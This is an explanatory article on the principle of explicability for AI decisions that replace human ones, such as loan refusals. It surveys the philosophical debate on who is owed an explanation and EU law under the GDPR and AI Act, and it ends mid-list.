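# Explicability of AI decisions made in place of a human

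## What does it mean to require that an AI's decisions be explicable?

Explicability is a principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). A decision is explicable when someone can explain why it was reached and someone is accountable for it. The principle matters most where an AI system decides something that a person used to decide, such as whether a customer gets a loan or a prisoner gets parole. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) introduced the term to the debate in *AI4People*, and the European Union's expert group on AI adopted it within months.

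Suppose a bank's loan officer used to accept or refuse each private customer's application after looking at income, debts and repayment history. The bank now delegates that judgement to a machine-learning system. Delegation means letting another agent, human or artificial, decide or act in one's place. The bank is still the decision-maker, since it uses the system to decide about others, and the applicant is the decision-recipient. If the system refuses her application, the officer passes on the refusal but may be unable to tell her why the bank turned her down.

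### Why the officer may have no answer

Loan refusals by older lending software were easier to explain. Programmers wrote the software's rules by hand, such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income", so anyone with the rules could look up the one that led to a refusal.

Engineers build a learned model without writing its rules. They start with a general formula that contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it the records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. A training procedure compares the formula's output for each borrower with what that borrower did, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula gives usable estimates of risk for people who were not in the records, and the bank refuses loans to applicants whose estimated risk is above a level it chooses.

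Some learned models are easy to follow. In a linear regression every input has its own weight, so an employee can see how far an extra £1,000 of debt moves the score. A decision tree is a chain of if-then questions. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) contrast such models with deep neural networks, where thousands of parameters interact across several layers in non-linear ways. In such a network the effect of a debt can depend on income, past repayments and everything else in the form, and nobody can conclusively trace the output to a particular combination of inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters. They also choose each word partly at random, so the same input may produce different outputs.

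A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its workings why it produced a given output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), whose cases include loan qualification and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the way machine learning works at scale. All three can occur at one bank. The firm that built the system may keep its design secret, the officer may be unable to read code, and an engineer with full access may still fail to find the reason for a refusal. Secrecy and dependence on suppliers are fairly common in finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by two British regulators in which half the respondents reported only partly understanding the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

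Hand-written rules don't fully solve the problem either. The same paper cites an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. An officer could look up one rule in a book of several thousand, but could hardly grasp how all the rules together sort applicants.

How much explicability matters depends on what the model is used for. In the ratings in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, credit and insurance underwriting scores high for both model complexity and the explainability needed. Document summarisation scores just as high for complexity but low for explainability. An applicant who is refused a loan may be unable to buy a house, which is more serious than the time a bank employee loses to a clumsy summary.

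### Where the principle comes from

Floridi and his co-authors did not set out to invent a principle. By 2018 many organisations had published lists of values for AI, and a committee of 12 experts, with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in the chair, compared six of them:

- the Asilomar AI Principles
- the Montreal Declaration
- *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers
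- a report by a House of Lords committee
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, researchers and civil society groups

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) later gave the criteria for choosing the lists. Each list had to be recent, address AI's effect on society as a whole rather than on one industry, and come from a reputable organisation of at least national scope that brought together several kinds of stakeholder.

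The six lists contain 47 principles. Most of them fit under four headings already used in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people make their own decisions) and justice (share benefits fairly and do not discriminate). In all six lists, Floridi and colleagues also found some call to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". They merged these, which did not fit under the four headings, into a fifth principle, explicability. It has two parts: intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

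Floridi and Cowls start from the roles of doctor and patient to explain why medicine did not need this fifth principle. With AI, they write, "we" might be either one. A small fraction of humanity designs the systems, and nearly everyone else lives with the results. The lending system's designers are in the doctor's position and the applicant is in the patient's, while the officer, who uses a tool someone else built, is somewhere in between. Floridi and Cowls therefore want intelligibility both for experts, such as engineers, and for non-experts, such as patients and business customers.

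The other four principles in the framework also depend on explicability. People must understand what an AI system does before they can tell whether it does good or harm. Justice requires that someone answer for a bad outcome, which requires some understanding of why it happened.

The link to autonomy bears most directly on delegation. People who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide, unlike patients who lose autonomy involuntarily, for instance through a loss of mental capacity. Floridi and colleagues do not object to this as such, but propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which humans keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may cede a decision for overriding reasons, such as efficacy, but must in principle be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Under this model, the bank may let the system decide on loans if the system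 assesses risk better than the bank's officers do, provided the bank can return those decisions to the officers.

The model fits the bank better than it fits the applicant, who delegated nothing. The paper concedes something similar when it says that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is unequally spread across society. It treats this inequality as a question of justice.

The survey of documents is limited evidence. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six lists came from global initiatives or from Western liberal democracies. A count of documents can also show that many people ask for explicability without showing that they are right to ask or that they all want the same thing.

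### Three demands under one word

The founding article itself contains several requests. In its account of autonomy, the choice to delegate must rest on "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us". This knowledge is a forecast about applications that nobody has yet submitted, and the bank's directors need it before they hand loan decisions over to the AI.

The question of intelligibility, "how does it work?", is about the system. An engineer could answer it in general terms without mentioning any applicant.

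Recommendation 4, one of the article's 20 proposals to policy makers, calls for individuals to be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", especially after unwanted consequences. Here the request comes after the decision, from the person affected. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a refused applicant would learn how the bank handles applications in general or why it refused hers. The article's remark about justice, that accountability requires some understanding of why an outcome arose, favours an explanation of her own case.

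A system is predictable if an observer can say in advance what it will do. It is transparent if an observer has access to its inner workings, such as its code, weights, training data or rules. A decision is explicable if someone can explain why it came out as it did and someone answers for it. The loan example shows that these three properties differ, and formal logic can make the differences exact.

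Suppose the bank runs thousands of invented applications through the system before launch. If the system always gives the same score to the same form, its staff can learn in advance what it will do with a large range of customers. They can do this without knowing why it does any of it. (General-purpose models are harder to forecast. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Computer Weekly quotes, describes their behaviour as often difficult to predict, "even for developers".)

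Or suppose the bank publishes the code and every parameter. The system is now highly transparent, but the applicant can't easily work out the reasons for the decision from a very long file of numbers.

Explicability can also exist without much transparency or predictability. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan. An analyst might resubmit her form with one entry changed and find that the bank would have lent to her on an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The head of lending might then confirm that she was refused because of her income and take responsibility for the refusal. The applicant now has an explanation of a kind and a person to argue with, although the code is still secret and the analyst may have no idea what the system will do with the next form. Whether such an explanation is good enough is a separate question.

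An organisation can provide accountability, one half of explicability, without the other half, an explanation. A bank, for example, could compensate every wrongly refused applicant without finding out what had gone wrong. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) listed no-fault insurance among the possible accountability mechanisms in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018. The group thought that money might settle a wrongly rejected medical claim, but that a victim of discrimination may also need an explanation.

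Engineers have also tried to keep the terms distinct. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, defines explicability as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood", and transparency as openness to inspection with nothing hidden. It compares explicability to a pupil showing the working behind an answer. For accountability, the specification requires the documentation for each processing or data element to include a means of identifying who is liable for correcting errors.

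The meaning of "transparency" varies more, and several writers use it narrowly to mean access. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), it can mean only that the information is available, whether or not a human can easily understand it. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) describes a perfectly transparent system as one whose makers share all the source code and training data, and treats transparency as the only one of these qualities that anyone can measure objectively. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), the word still primarily means disclosing technical properties. But teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute uses it much more broadly, to include knowing why a model behaved as it did and being able to justify the outcome.

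The meaning of "explainability" also varies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use it for the question of why a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for the question of how. They note that the US standards agency NIST defines the two terms the other way round. Because such terms are ambiguous, if a regulator tells a bank to be "transparent", the bank might produce a technical archive or send a letter to each applicant, and could claim to have complied either way.

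### How the EU's expert group took the principle up

The European Commission had appointed the 52-member expert group, which included Floridi, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group's December 2018 draft adopted all five AI4People principles. In a footnote, AI HLEG explained that it used "explicability" instead of "explainability", the usual term in the literature, to cover both transparency and accountability. But the principle's heading is "Operate transparently", so the draft had already begun to use one of the three demands to represent them all.

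The group presented the final version of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The guidelines contain seven requirements, with transparency and accountability as separate items. Under transparency, developers and users of AI should explain systems and their decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. Bordt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the group treated explainability as part of transparency, but used explicability for both a separate ethical principle and the procedural side of fairness. The guidelines are not legally binding, but according to Floridi and Cowls they influenced the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries.

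The group accepted in its final text that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. It wrote that these "black box" cases may require other "explicability measures", namely traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

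This is a considerable concession. Traceability and auditability give access to records and workings, which is transparency. A notice about what the system can do helps people form expectations, which is closer to predictability. None of these measures supplies the reason for a particular refusal, so a bank could keep full logs, pass an audit and publish its error rates, yet be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her. The philosopher Scott Robbins has since objected that the principle should apply to the decision instead of the AI. The expert group left the required degree of explicability to judgement, writing that it depends heavily on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be.

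## Who owes an explanation to whom, and what is it for?

The EU's expert group said that how explicable a system must be depends on context, which leaves a bank unsure how strictly the principle binds it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that binds unless something weightier overrides it. Medical ethicists usually understand their four principles this way. For example, a doctor must weigh respecting a patient's wishes against avoiding harm when the two conflict. The duty of explicability arises only where an algorithm's output is morally significant, above all where it assesses a person in a way that affects her life. A bank that refuses loans by algorithm therefore has a duty to make its system explicable, while nobody has a duty to explain the moves of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program.

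Several things can outweigh this duty. Doctors may be right to use a diagnostic system that finds more cancers than they do, even if nobody understands how it works. An emergency service may not have time to wait for an explanation, and a full account of a hiring decision might expose private details about applicants. Cheon adds that simple, readable models sometimes rely on inputs that stand in for race or gender, so making a model readable can lead to discrimination.

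Speed and privacy hardly apply to the loan, since the bank can wait a few minutes and the applicant already knows her own finances. The bank's best excuse is accuracy, if a more complex model makes fewer mistakes about who will repay. But Cheon also says that any trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept or consent to it. That condition is hard to meet here, because people who need a mortgage will put up with almost any method of assessment, so their consent would prove little.

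### The people around a refused loan

Cheon distinguishes five roles in making and using a decision system, and one person can hold several of them. For example, someone who picks a film from Netflix's recommendations both uses the algorithm and lives with the result. In a bank, different people usually hold the roles, and the bank's role as decision-maker divides in two, because the directors adopt the system and the loan officer works with it. Cheon leaves the content of the explanations to a separate article, but the roles suggest roughly what each person would need to know about a refused loan.

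| Role | Who holds it | What they need to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineers at the software firm | Which inputs drive the scores and where the system goes wrong, so that they can repair it and equip the bank to explain it |
| Managing-user | The bank's directors | What the system can and can't do, for which applicants it is unreliable, and whether officers can explain its refusals |
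| Algorithm-user | The loan officer | What counted against this applicant, how heavily, and when to disregard the score |
| Decision-recipient | The applicant | Why the bank refused her, in terms she can check against her own records, and who can reconsider |
| Regulator | The financial supervisor | How the bank treats applicants in general, and whether the explanations it gives them are accurate |

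Everyone in the table except the applicant bears some of the duty. Developers come first, because only they can build the system so that others can explain it. Even a conscientious officer can do little to explain a decision if given only a score. The directors should insist on a system that can be explained, and regulators should ensure this wherever the stakes are morally significant.

Only some of the people who ask for an explanation are owed one for their own sake. Explanations help engineers find bugs, but Cheon thinks engineers can build a reliable system without explanations. Regulators mostly ask on behalf of the public. That leaves decision-recipients and decision-makers, and Cheon argues that they need explanations for different purposes.

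### Trust for the applicant, control for the officer

For recipients, the purpose of an explanation is warranted trust, meaning trust they have because the system really is trustworthy. Cheon sees no moral duty to give explanations that only make people more trusting, since people can trust things that don't deserve it, though a bank might like its customers to have such explanations. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, had already defended a right to explanation on grounds of trust.

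Cheon takes from the philosopher Karen Jones the idea that a trustworthy agent is both competent and responsive. A responsive agent treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to do what that person expects. Software can be competent but not responsive, so Cheon looks for responsiveness in the whole arrangement of software, staff, tests and regulation. Such an arrangement can let people trust a pill even if nobody knows how it works, as long as trials have proved it safe and effective and people know when to take it. Cheon argues that lending is different because applicants expect a fair process as well as an accurate result, and nobody can check whether a process is fair if its basis is unknown.

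This last step is open to doubt. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, recounts Krishnan's (2020) reply that the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to reveal bias. If she is right, a bank could show that its refusals don't fall unfairly on one group, much as a drug trial shows that a pill works. That would justify considerable trust in the system as a whole, but a particular applicant still wouldn't know whether the bank had used the right figures for her.

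For decision-makers, the purpose of an explanation is to preserve their autonomy. The officer has to be able to accept, modify or reject the system's recommendation, and that requires some understanding of how the system works and where it fails. Cheon gives the example of a doctor whose software tells her only that a patient has skin cancer. Even if the software diagnoses better than she does, she has to answer to her patient for a conclusion she can't defend.

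Robbins regards this kind of control as the only purpose of explicability, and concludes that explanations should go to the user of the system. He argues that an applicant may learn that the bank refused her because her debts were too high for her income, but without expertise she can't tell whether that was a justifiable ground. Cheon replies that control isn't the only purpose, and that applicants may need explanations even if explanations alone are not enough for them. This reply is clearly right for some errors, since an applicant needs no expertise to notice that the bank has counted a debt she paid off last year. She would probably need help judging whether lenders should use the ratio of debt to income at all, or set the limit where they do.

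### Does the person responsible need the system's reasons?

Cheon's doctor can't properly answer for a diagnosis she doesn't understand. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) develops this thought into a full argument, using an example about hiring. A company's fully automated system ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants for a management post because of her race and gender. If Herbert, the human resources manager, had rejected her on those grounds, she could rightly blame him. But no person rejected her, so there seems to be no one to blame. Matthias (2004) called this a responsibility gap.

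Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. People who can expect to be blamed have an incentive to be careful. April also has a claim to justice that a victim of a natural disaster lacks, because people set up and ran the system that harmed her.

It is hard to single out anyone who built or bought the system for blame, because so many people contributed to it. Even thorough testing may not have revealed how it would treat an unusual combination of features. It may also be the least biased system anyone could have built, in which case its makers did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore want a human in the loop in many cases, so that the system recommends and a person makes the final decision.

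This is still not enough, because of the epistemic condition on responsibility: people are directly responsible for doing something only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the death. Suppose Herbert follows the recommendation of a system that is biased but officially accredited. He knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination, and there is again a responsibility gap even with a human in the loop.

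An explanation could close this gap by showing Herbert what the system relied on. If it relied directly on April's race, he would see this. If it relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black, become suspicious, and check how the system had rated similar candidates.

Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert has read the applications himself and puts April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons such as her grades and work experience. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. The recommendation is therefore pointless when it matches the choice he would have made anyway, and when it differs he can't use it responsibly, even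 though it could improve his decision.

Baum and colleagues conclude that he needs the system's motivating reasons, the considerations that led to its output. He can then compare these with the normative reasons, the facts that actually count for or against hiring April. On their account, information counts as a motivating reason if it plays the right part in producing the output, so the software doesn't have to be aware of anything.

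The explanation should also give the weight of each reason and show how the reasons affect one another. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the Yale degree, as a mark against April's integrity, or both. Learning that the system would have recommended April without the bribe doesn't show which of these it did. Similarly, the loan applicant whom the bank would have accepted on £45,000 can't tell whether her income counted against her directly or made her debts weigh more.

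The argument works well for hidden bias but less well for disagreement. Agreement between Herbert and the system is still useful if it gives him justified confidence in a doubtful judgement. When they disagree, he need not choose arbitrarily if one of them has the better track record, as Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote. They answer that the records may be equally good, and that in hiring it is hard to establish whether anyone chose the best candidate. Banks can check their decisions more easily because they find out which borrowers repaid, though they never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

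An officer who can't see the system's reasons still bears some blame for knowingly refusing someone on grounds the officer can't identify. The person refused can resent that choice, though it is a less serious wrong than discrimination.

Buijsman argues that someone must be able to explain the final decision, but that a person can do this without the system's reasons if the system has a suitably limited role. A loan officer might use an opaque tool to flag figures worth checking, then decide on grounds that the officer can state and defend. The system's reasons become necessary when the officer treats its verdict as a ground for refusal. Buijsman therefore warns against AI whose output is close in content to the decision, and a lending system that outputs "refuse" is almost stating the decision.

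Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and people who also saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem, too much reliance on the system, among 181 professional recruiters. They did worse with a highly accurate system than with a less accurate one because they put in less effort.

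Explanations haven't reliably solved either problem. In several studies that Buijsman cites, counterfactuals or lists of the most important features made little or no difference to how well people relied on the system. In a few others, explanations designed to make the output easy to check did reduce over-reliance. Giving Herbert the system's reasons might therefore let him resolve the disagreement, but only if they are in a form he can test.

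Most of the argument does not apply when there is no human in the loop. Baum and colleagues accept full automation in some cases, such as self-driving cars that prove clearly safer than human drivers and leave no time for a handover, or film recommendations, where little is at stake. A loan refusal is neither urgent nor trivial, so they would presumably want an officer to make it. If the bank automates its refusals anyway, nobody receives the system's reasons before the decision takes effect. There is still a case for investigating afterwards what went wrong and who should have prevented it. Baum and colleagues allow for this, as well as for strict legal liability and for compensating people who have nobody to blame.

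Even when there is a human in the loop, the explanation goes to that person, called Herbert in Baum and colleagues' example. They think that April, the person affected by the decision, deserves one too, but an argument about what Herbert must know can't show that.

### What an applicant could do with an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the person affected by a decision. Her argument applies whether a human or a machine decides. Her first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and executes without telling him the charge. He can't contest the verdict, and he couldn't have avoided it by obeying the rules because he never learned what they were.

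Vredenburgh treats a right as a constraint on decision-makers that meets three conditions. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable. She calls the interest in this case informed self-advocacy. It includes having some say in the rules, being able to plan to meet them, and being able to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. A loan applicant advocates for herself in these ways when she objects to a lending criterion, pays down a debt before she applies, or challenges a refusal.

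This interest is important in institutions where some people hold power over others who can't realistically stay out. Vredenburgh includes private firms that distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life. That would include banks wherever people have to borrow to study or buy a home.

Many people would struggle to use evidence of unfairness without an explanation, even if the evidence is easier to provide. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score also needs to know why the employer thought it relevant. Otherwise, she is unlikely to know that the employer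 used it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure.

The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind differ from the ones Herbert needs. To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally helps to satisfy them. To contest a decision or influence a rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons in its favour. They don't usually need to know the motives behind a particular decision for either purpose. For instance, the Australian government detected welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it wrongly assigned seasonal workers an income in periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

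Cost is the most serious objection. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, an accurate one too hard to understand, and a personal one too expensive to produce for everybody. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free access to experts to help them use it. Welfare caseworkers already do this. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. A free adviser could also help Robbins's applicant judge whether her debt ratio was a fair ground for refusal, and spot patterns across many clients that no single applicant would see.

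A high-level rule still won't expose every error in an individual file. Vredenburgh partly allows for this, since she would require more personal explanations in societies where people depend heavily on credit, and fewer where lenders use a variety of scoring models. When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement, and uses this to explain why United States law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal but requires an explanation in discrimination cases only when there is evidence of discrimination.

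### Is there a general right?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power needs publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system, which comes closest to Vredenburgh's proposal. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They also see no justification for demanding more of certain automated decisions than of comparable policies in social and natural science.

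They accept some exceptions, such as when only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Their rarity may not be decisive, because neither the bank nor the applicant can usually tell in advance which refusals belong to this group, so the bank can't explain only those. Catching a few errors could justify explaining every refusal, just as a shop gives every customer a receipt though few will need one. Whether it does depends on how much explanations cost and whether a second review would catch the same errors.

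Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) make a narrower objection to Vredenburgh's argument. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can independently check it. They argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the relevant criteria as they go. Self-advocacy alone therefore can't support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may justify a full explanation in particular cases. Their objection seems stronger for hiring a manager than for lending, where the bank at least knows in advance that it wants borrowers who will repay.

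Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from explanations. Her example is a mortgage application that fails because the applicant has no long-term loan history. This explanation identifies a factor that affected the decision and that the applicant can work on, but it doesn't explain why loan history mattered, which the applicant needs to know to judge the decision. The lender might value a long loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because richer people tend to have one, which would be less fair.

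Taylor sees three obstacles. With complex systems, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify which factors made the difference. Asking software for its reasons may not make sense, and she compares it to asking a cloud why it rained on her. And if institutions had to provide such explanations, the public would scrutinise them far more closely than it ever scrutinised bank managers.

The second obstacle is less serious than it looks, because Baum and colleagues need only information that plays a certain part in producing the output, and software can contain such information without being a rational agent. The justification for using loan history can come from the bank, which chose to lend by this method and can fairly be asked to defend it. If the bank's only defence is that the training procedure found a correlation, the applicant learns something important about how the bank treats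 people, namely that it judges them by a correlation it cannot otherwise justify.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally. She admits that it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and autonomy. It might protect them quite well across the bank's lending as a whole, but it does much less for a single applicant, who can't learn from a table of refusal rates what to change or whether the bank misread her file. Buijsman adds that outcomes tend to get worse when people can't challenge the reasoning behind a decision, because mistakes then go uncorrected.

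The bank may also owe her something besides good outcomes. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that automated decision-making sometimes violates those duties. On that view, an applicant has a complaint if the bank never properly considered her case, even if its overall lending record is excellent.

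## What do laws require to be explained?

A bank's legal duty to explain a refused loan depends on where it lends. Two European Union laws are relevant: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, lenders had to give reasons for refusing loans long before they used machine learning.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person give a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble,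 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by the right.

If a company makes such decisions about someone, Article 15(1)(h) also gives her the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide the same information even if she doesn't ask.

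Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears only in Recital 71, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. From 2016 onwards, scholars therefore argued about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman thought it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (the philosopher who later chaired the AI4People committee) replied in 2017 that it gave people only a right to be informed. They pointed out that companies have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they argued that it has the same meaning. Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

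### When is a score a decision?

Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency instead of calculating their own. SCHUFA, a German agency, estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a case in which a lender refused credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer demanded information about the logic behind the score.

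SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculated scores but did not itself refuse anyone a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the consumer nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR, while the lender could pass on the score but could not explain where it came from. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duties in Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as on the lender. The judgment left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed it.

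The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by adding a human who approves whatever the software recommends. The judgment concerned a score from another firm, but the same reasoning would presumably apply to a bank's own system. A loan officer who follows the score in nearly every case "draws strongly" on it, while one who uses it only to pick out figures to check, as Buijsman recommends, probably does not. The phrase gives little guidance for the many officers who will fall in between.

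### The €10 phone contract

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a company must tell people about the logic of automated decisions. The CJEU answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile phone operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

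It had told her very little. It explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had rejected her saying it was poor.

A federal court ruled against D&B in October 2019. The city authorities in Vienna, who had to enforce the ruling, then decided that D&B had done enough, even though it had provided nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should hand over. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

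- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true.

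### What the Court said D&B must explain

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. The court relied mainly on the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people use their right to contest an automated decision. They can't do so properly unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

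The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Since the GDPR also requires this information to be concise and intelligible, neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complex to explain. D&B also had to explain why the good score it had sent CK differed from the assessment that had kept her from getting the contract.

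The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant's bank, for example, could tell her that it would have accepted her on an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

The ruling requires an explanation, which is one of the three demands that people make under the name of explicability. It doesn't require access to the system's workings, and treats such access as inadequate by itself. CK can get a copy of her own data under another part of Article 15, but that gives her only the system's inputs. The ruling also doesn't require the company to make its future decisions predictable. The applicant might guess that a rise to £45,000 would get her the loan next year, but the bank could have retrained its system by then. The accountability half of explicability is present too, because a particular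 company owes the explanation and, under Article 22, must provide a human who can reconsider the decision.

The standard is lower than the one Baum and colleagues set for a responsible decision-maker, who needs to know what role each reason played. The applicant can't learn from the £45,000 figure what role her income played. She could object if the bank had recorded her income wrongly, but she could say little against the way the bank used it.

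It is also unclear how CK could find out whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that companies could provide false information if people can't check it. The CJEU replied that people can check the accuracy of their own data, but this doesn't show whether the company used the data as it claims. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a right to compare her score with other people's. This is a weakness, given that D&B's first account appeared to contradict the facts.

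### Trade secrets

A court or data protection authority can do some of the checking. The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. For example, the company could give a judge other customers' scores without showing them to CK. Staff at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so disclosure to them doesn't make the information public.

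An Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state can't decide in advance how to balance the person's right of access against the company's secrets. The balance may still favour the company on particular details, but it should not leave the person with no information at all.

This means the bank can't end the discussion with the loan applicant by saying that its supplier keeps the design secret. But the dispute may take years to resolve. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

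### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's main gap is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer seriously considers an application and treats an automated score as one piece of evidence, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the system's logic only for decisions that fall under Article 22. The AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions.

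Under Article 86, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces in its current form, a person can demand an explanation when three conditions hold:

- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is on the list of high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure.
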